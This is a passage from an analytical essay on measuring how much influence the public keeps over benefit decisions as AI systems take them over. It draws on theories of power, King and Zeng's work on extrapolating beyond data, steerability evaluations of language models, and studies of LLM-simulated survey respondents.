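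This reply is plausible, but Weber is less even-handed about splicing errors, in which the splicing machinery occasionally cuts at the wrong place. He expects them to add little, partly because they are rare and random, yet he counts point mutations, which are also rare and random. Including splicing errors probably wouldn't reverse the result, because they would have to multiply the number of variants several hundredfold to match his 22 million.

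By the 2017 paper, Weber considers biological normality "a difficult concept" and replaces it with degrees of possibility. Building on Maximilian Huber's logic of biological possibility, he ranks states by how many changes are needed to reach them and how much each change counts. Making a protein with two altered links takes two changes to the DNA, but at least four changes if one reassigns tRNAs instead, because someone has to restore each tRNA afterwards so that the cell can read the rest of the gene normally. This ranking avoids a sharp line between normal and abnormal states, but the analyst still has to decide how much each kind of change counts and how large a total to allow.

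The same rule applies to preferences. If an analyst counts a wish for full automation as relevant because ten years of good experience with AI could lead the public to want it, she should also count a wish for a ban that a scandal could provoke within ten years. If she excludes the wish for a ban because scandals are unpredictable, she repeats Weber's mistake about splicing errors.

### From genes to preferences

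Suppose there are eight possible levels of AI use in benefit decisions. Over the past twenty years the public has wanted only two of them, each half of the time, and one of those is the present level. Foreign surveys and past shifts of opinion suggest that the public could come to want two more within a decade. Department A adopts whichever level the public wants. Department B does so only for the two levels the public has wanted before, and otherwise stays at the present level. The table gives the specificity of public preference in bits, weighting each included preference equally.

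| Preferences included | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| The two held in the past | 1 | 1 |
| The four that people have held or could come to hold | 2 | 0.81 |
| All eight | 3 | 0.54 |

If a new AI system turned Department A into Department B, the public would exercise as much influence as before, as long as it kept its old preferences. However, its available influence would fall by more than half.

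The parallel with genes has limits. Even exercised influence is partly counterfactual, because crediting the public with a change in policy means claiming that the policy would have been different if opinion had stayed the same. A public can also exercise influence without changing its mind. For example, ministers might keep staff in charge of benefit decisions for decades only because they know voters would punish any change. A historical distribution doesn't capture this influence, because opinion never varied. "Exercised influence" in the table therefore means only influence through changes of mind.

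Another difference is that the people and systems whose power is in question can shape what others want. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, point out that people often adapt their wishes to what they think they can get. These beliefs may result from someone else's power, most simply through censorship. Suppose AI systems that select the news made it very unlikely that anyone would come to want a ban. A relevance test based on what people could come to want would then exclude the ban, and the measured loss of influence would shrink because the manipulation had worked.

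To avoid this, an analyst could ask what people might want if those AI systems did not select their news. She would then need to decide which influences on opinion to remove, since people always form their views under some influence. Lukes and Haglund ask how anyone could tell which wants are genuinely a person's own, but they don't offer a method.

### Power and luck

Political philosophers have mostly understood power as something people can have without using it. Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, ties power to getting what one wants, including what one would get if one wanted something else. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, defines power over an outcome as the extent to which agents can voluntarily determine it. By either account, Department A's public has more power than Department B's, even if both publics have always got what they wanted.

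Brian Barry separates power from luck. In his terms, as Lukes and Haglund report them, your luck is how likely you are to get your way if you make no effort, and your decisiveness is how much an effort would add to that likelihood. Suppose a department would do what the public wants 80% of the time without any pressure, and a public campaign would reverse half of its refusals. The public's luck is 0.8 and its decisiveness is 0.1, so with a campaign it succeeds 90% of the time. If the department's aims then change so that it would do what the public wants only 20% of the time without pressure, luck falls to 0.2, decisiveness rises to 0.4 and success with a campaign falls to 60%. An analyst who tracked only decisiveness would report that the public's influence had quadrupled, even though the campaign still reverses half of the refusals and decisiveness rose only because the department refuses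 more often.

Barry's own measure of power avoids this. It gives an actor more power the wider the range of unfavourable preferences among other people within which he is decisive. In Y = f(X, Z), Goldman's account varies X, what the actor wants, while Barry's varies the part of Z that consists of other actors' aims. Suppose a public could get any level of AI use it wanted when AI developers were indifferent, but no level that they opposed. With the developers indifferent, the public would fully pass Goldman's test but still do badly on Barry's. A measure of available influence should therefore state whose preferences it varies.

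If every way the others might vote has equal weight, as in the coin-flip model, a member of a permanent minority has as much voting power as anyone else, and her constant defeats are bad luck. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham 2023) discusses Arash Abizadeh's reply that this ignores "the power of numbers", which someone has when others are disposed to act in concert with her. On Abizadeh's view, what a person can do depends partly on what other people actually want, so a measure that considers every preference they could have, instead of their actual ones, leaves out part of her power.

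The political scientist Keith Dowding extends Barry's idea, saying that capitalists enjoy "systematic luck" because the structure of society often gives them what they want without their acting. Lukes and Haglund object that politicians' electoral prospects depend on how businesses behave, so businesses constrain politicians just by carrying on as usual. Voters can have the same effect. If ministers cancel an AI trial because they expect public anger, the public gets what it wants without trying, which is luck by Barry's definition. But the ministers would have continued the trial if the public had wanted it, so the outcome depended on public preference. If the ministers had cancelled it for their own reasons, the outcome would have been the same whatever the public wanted. The function f separates these cases because it records whether the outcome depends on preferences, not whether anyone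 acted.

Abizadeh (2025) goes further and defends a kind of power in which outcomes occur without the agent playing any causal role. The indices based on f would not count it. Leaving it out seems right when the question is whether human wishes still affect what happens, since "power" would otherwise cover some of the cases that political scientists call congruence.

### Two quantities under one name

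Much of the disagreement disappears if exercised and available influence have separate names. Two analysts could accept every figure in the table for Departments A and B and still disagree about whether the public "lost influence" when A turned into B. A historian explaining why AI use rose over twenty years needs exercised influence, because preferences that nobody held explain none of the rise. Someone deciding whether to sign a contract that would turn A into B also needs to know about available influence.

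A practical disagreement remains about how much an unused ability is worth. A defender of exercised influence can say that the public gives up little if it loses the ability to get something it will never want, and that faster or fairer decisions could easily be worth more. This is a reasonable argument about a pilot scheme that the department could end next year. It is weaker for arrangements that are hard to reverse, because opinion has longer to change. If opinion moves each year by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, then after t years

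Standard deviation = 3√t

which is 3 points after one year and 15 after twenty-five. An analyst who cares only about influence that people will exercise should still use a much wider distribution for a permanent change than for a pilot. Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss, so a distribution based on year-to-year changes would be too narrow to test their claim, even for someone who attaches no value to unused abilities.

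Lukes and Haglund doubt that any measure of power can be free of value judgements. They argue that one person has more power overall than another if she can bring about more significant outcomes, and that people with different values will disagree about which outcomes are significant. Their argument applies most clearly to available influence, where the analyst includes preferences that nobody has held. She has to decide how much the ability to obtain a ban counts relative to the ability to obtain a slightly faster decision, and she can't settle this from a record of past opinion. Exercised influence does take its weights from that record, but choosing to use it is also a judgement about what matters.

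## What can be known about responses to preferences nobody has held?

An analyst who measures available influence has to include preferences that nobody has held, so she has no record of how governments responded to them. Under a wide distribution, much of the index can rest on guesses about f. Even an analyst who cares about available influence therefore has a reason to prefer a historical distribution, which covers fewer preferences but lets her compare f with what governments did.

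### How far the data reach

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) examines this problem in political statistics. An analyst can fit an equation to past US data and estimate fairly well how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation gives an estimate for a rise of 200 points, although the data contain nothing like it. The confidence interval for that estimate is calculated as if the equation still held that far out, so it can be much too narrow.

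King and Zeng's simplest test is whether the supposed case lies within the range of the data. With one variable, that range runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. In Pew's US series, concern about AI has ranged from 37% to 52%, so a public with 80% concerned fails the test. A value can pass and still be far from any data. None of the six surveys found a figure between 38% and 50%, so 44% passes but is at least 6 points from every observation. They therefore also measure the distance between the supposed case and each observation.

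With several variables, the range becomes the smallest convex region that contains all the data points, and unusual combinations of values can fall outside it. King and Zeng asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. The data include autocracies, but none similar enough to Canada in other respects, so the question requires extrapolation. They then supposed that every autocracy in a large dataset became a full democracy and every full democracy became an autocracy. Of the 5,814 cases, each representing one country in one year, 71.6% fell outside the region.

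This is a problem for historical distributions too. Suppose concern varied between 37% and 52% while staff handled every benefit claim, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since software began handling half of them. A fall to 40% would be an ordinary change of opinion, within the historical range, but the data include no case of concern that low while software handled half the claims.

King and Zeng also prove that models can disagree more the further a case is from the data. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give almost the same outcome at a central point of the data, x*, and whose slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size. Between x* and another point x, the first model's outcome can change by at most L₁|x − x*| and the second's by at most L₂|x − x*|. Ignoring the small difference at x*,

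|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂)|x − x*|

This is an upper limit, so two models may agree even far from the data. The proof doesn't cover functions that jump, as Rule B does when the public's demand passes 0.2. While demand stays within ±0.2, nobody could distinguish Rule B from a department that never responds, but just beyond 0.2 their outcomes differ by 0.2.

### A straight line and a curve that levels off

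Suppose past preferences were spread evenly over ±0.2, the other factors again have a variance of 0.01, and the department's true response is

g(X) = X / √(1 + 6.25X²)

This curve follows public preferences closely at first, then levels off towards 0.4. An analyst who doesn't know its shape fits a straight line and, with enough data, finds a slope of 0.93.

| Public's preference | Straight line | Levelling-off curve |
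|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

Within ±0.2 the two never differ by more than 0.01, while the other factors typically move the outcome by 0.1. The analyst would need about 8,000 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting the curve at the 5% significance level. With 40 yearly observations, her 95% confidence interval for the outcome at 1 would typically run from about 0.65 to 1.2, above the true value of 0.37.

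Under the historical distribution, the response slope is 0.93 whether she uses the line or the curve. Under the uniform distribution over ±1, it is 0.93 with the line and 0.49 with the curve. She can't tell from her data whether the line or the curve is right, and King and Zeng point out that searching for a better model won't help without better data, better theory or a different question.

She can, however, calculate how much of the slope her data determine, because the slope weights each response ratio by the square of the preference. Suppose she knows that the department fully delivers every change up to 0.2, and assumes only that it delivers between none and all of any larger change demanded. The slope could then be as high as 1 under any of the three distributions, but its lowest possible value differs greatly between them.

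| Distribution | Weight on preferences within ±0.2 | Lowest possible slope | Lowest if larger demands never get less than smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (±0.2) | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cross-national (±0.5) | 6.4% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Uniform (±1) | 0.8% | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Under the uniform distribution, more than 99% of the slope depends on responses that nobody has seen. The last column adds the modest assumption that asking for more never gets the public less. Under that assumption, the worst possible department is one that follows Rule A. The assumption is plausible but not certain, since a supplier might respond to a demand for a ban with a lawsuit that leaves the public with nothing. An analyst who uses a wide distribution should publish such a range, with the assumptions behind it, instead of one figure from a fitted line.

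Sometimes theory can replace the missing data. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accepted that their tests may be too conservative if the stronger assumptions behind their critics' proposed measures are correct, but argued that researchers are usually not certain of those assumptions. Felsenthal and Machover could be certain about the 1958 Council of Ministers because the treaty fixed the result of all 64 possible divisions, including any that never occurred, but there is no law that sets how a department responds to each level of public concern.

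### Giving an AI system unfamiliar instructions

An analyst can't experiment on public opinion, but she can give an AI system the instructions that a public with unfamiliar wishes might want it to follow, and repeat the test thousands of times. She can then measure the system's own part of the response instead of extrapolating it.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind to measure how well language models follow a wide variety of goals when rewriting texts. They worried that tests based on real chats contain mostly common requests. For example, users often ask for a text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for one that is more formal and shorter.

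The researchers scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They drew 64 texts from 8,303 news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and television synopses, adjusting the draw so that unusual texts were as likely to appear as typical ones. They gave each text 32 goals, 2,048 in total. Each goal was to change three of the four scores, chosen at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7 in either direction and leave the fourth alone. Rare combinations of changes therefore came up as often as common ones. The instructions used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

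This is a uniform distribution over preferences, and it has the usual problem that it depends on the scale chosen. The scores for length cover 78 to 1,509 words. The midpoint of that range is about 790 words if every extra word counts equally, but about 340 if every doubling counts equally.

Chang and colleagues define steering error as the straight-line distance between the scores the user asked for and the scores of the model's text. They split it into error along the requested direction, as a proportion of the requested change, and side effects, as a proportion of the total change the model made. Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants only the difficulty to rise, to 0.7. If the model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both, then

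Steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

Error along the requested direction = 0.1/0.3 = 0.33

Side effects = 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71

The response ratio here is 0.67, but a reader can't tell from it that formality changed as much as difficulty. The same problem could arise if the public asked for faster benefit decisions and the software became stricter as well as faster.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.770 for a method that picked scores at random. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, but their side effects hardly shrank. Llama-3.3-70B had the smallest side effects of the Llama models, with a median of 0.718, about the same as in the example. More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem.

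Llama-3.3-70B also made larger errors on rarer requests. Its median error was 0.404 when users wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, as they tend to in ordinary writing, and 0.535 when users wanted them to move in opposite directions. A test made up mostly of common requests would therefore have made the model look easier to steer. The results barely changed when Chang and colleagues removed the adjustment for unusual source texts. But both versions drew the requested changes evenly, so this check doesn't show that the distribution of requests is unimportant.

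They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reduce steering error on difficulty and formality. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, and the gap in side effects between common and rare requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap closed mainly because side effects on common requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on rare requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Part of the rise may reflect an improvement, since the untrained model sometimes returned a text unchanged, which produces no side effects. Still, an analyst who tracked only the gap would miss that the model had barely improved at avoiding side effects on rare requests.

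### Newer models and conflicts of values

Companies have since replaced the models in that study, and formality is very different from anything a public would vote on. Tests from 2026 use newer models and instructions about values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, dilemmas between values such as security and independence. Each model answered neutrally, then as someone who favours one side, then as someone who favours the other. For each of ten values, the researchers checked whether the answers supported it most when the role favoured it and least when the role opposed it. The answers strictly followed this order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

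Zhang and colleagues also told two models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, to follow a single supreme value. That value then ranked first in all 20 cases, even when it was power or pleasure, which had previously ranked ninth or tenth with GPT-5.2. Another language model, GPT-4o, produced the scores, though its ratings agreed with human raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other.

A high average can still hide refusals. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about governments that restrict a human right. They ran the tests between June and October 2025 and scored the answers from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Changing the models' instructions from defending individual rights to defending government authority raised scores in English by an average of 3.10, out of a possible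 4. With the second instruction, Gemma 3 27B endorsed almost every restriction, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.4. Many readers will welcome that refusal, but it is also a limit that the model's developer set, so an analyst should list the demand as one the system refuses and say who could change that.

In many models, instructions barely change support for some values. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), support for benevolence and for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) stayed close to its default even when models were instructed to strongly reject these values. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini could generally reverse its usual priorities on request but was less reliable in Hindi, where instructing it to put honesty before justice slightly reduced how often it put honesty first, from 64.5% to 61.8%.

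A public also rarely ranks one value above all others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested whether models would act on a ranking of 16 values included in their instructions. The effects were inconsistent, and many models' choices matched the ranking less well than before. The paper cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. The results for single values therefore probably overstate how well systems would handle the mixed demands of a real public.

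### Between public opinion and the instructions

All these tests start from an instruction that someone has already written. The public can't instruct a benefits department's software itself. Voters would have to persuade ministers, ministers would have to direct the department, and the department would have to find a supplier willing to sell a system that does what they want. Let I be the instruction the system finally receives, so that

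I = h(X, Z)

Y = k(I, Z)

f(X, Z) = k(h(X, Z), Z)

Steerability tests measure k, but human influence also depends on h. If both are straight lines, the slope of f is the product of their slopes. Suppose the system carries out 95% of any change in its instructions, but ministers, officials and suppliers pass on only 10% of any change in public opinion. The slope of f is then 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095. If officials never change the instructions by more than 0.2, even a perfectly steerable system leaves the public with Rule A.

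A poor result on a steerability test is more informative. If the system doesn't carry out an instruction, the public can't get what it wants through that system, however responsive the officials are. The public may still get what it wants if the department can switch to another system or give the work back to staff, so the analyst should find out whether the contract allows either.

The division between h and k also becomes harder to draw as officials use AI more. If a language model drafts the advice that ministers read, or summarises letters from the public, it affects which instructions ministers give. An analyst could test that model too, by giving it invented letters asking for things nobody now wants. But she would still need to know how ministers respond to the summaries, and they won't answer the same question thousands of times as software can.

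### Language models as simulated publics

Some researchers have tried to get around the lack of data by having language models answer surveys in place of people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a model given people's demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that such answers can misrepresent how opinion varies within a population. An analyst measuring influence could use a simulated survey to ask what people would want after an event that hasn't happened, such as a sudden loss of jobs to AI, and build a preference distribution from the answers.

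*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls it "a consistent finding" that simulated opinion varies too little. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) likewise describes simulated samples that matched human averages but had too little variance. Both papers are summarising earlier research, much of it on older models, so the shortfall could be smaller in the newest models.

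In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people gave more varied answers when researchers supplied a real person's other survey answers instead of demographic details alone. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave three models about 20% to 80% of known human answers and had them predict the rest. The models generally did better than simple methods based on how similar the questions were in meaning. These results support using models to fill gaps in a survey, but they don't help much with preferences nobody has held, because no real answers exist to start from.

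The measured spread also depends on how the analyst obtains it. She can ask the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer, or read the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases where these two methods disagree even about a group's most likely answer.

Simulating preferences that vary too little lowers the variance share, as stable opinion did for the department that gave the public every change it wanted. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 and the simulated one is 0.1, the department's share falls from 0.8 to 0.5, though its slope stays at 1. When the response isn't linear, the slope can also be too high or too low. If preferences range over ±0.5 and the simulation covers only ±0.25, Rule A's slope rises from 0.57 to 0.94 and Rule B's falls from 0.94 to 0.49.

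The evidence about spread applies directly to measures of one person's influence, because the studies compare the answers of individuals. To measure a whole public's influence, the analyst needs to know how far average opinion would move between situations. Simulated individuals could be too alike while their average still moved by the right amount, or even by too much. *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that models' answers to the World Values Survey are biased by an amount that changes from topic to topic. Such bias would make the averages vary for reasons unrelated to what people want.

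An analyst can estimate how far a simulation understates the spread by running it on questions that real people have answered. To apply that estimate to a public that has just lost millions of jobs, she must assume that the model's errors would be the same for that public, which is the kind of extrapolation that King and Zeng warn about. Language models seem more useful for suggesting demands that she hasn't thought of. A worst-case test needs a list of demands but no probabilities, so it doesn't matter if the model misjudges how many people would make them.
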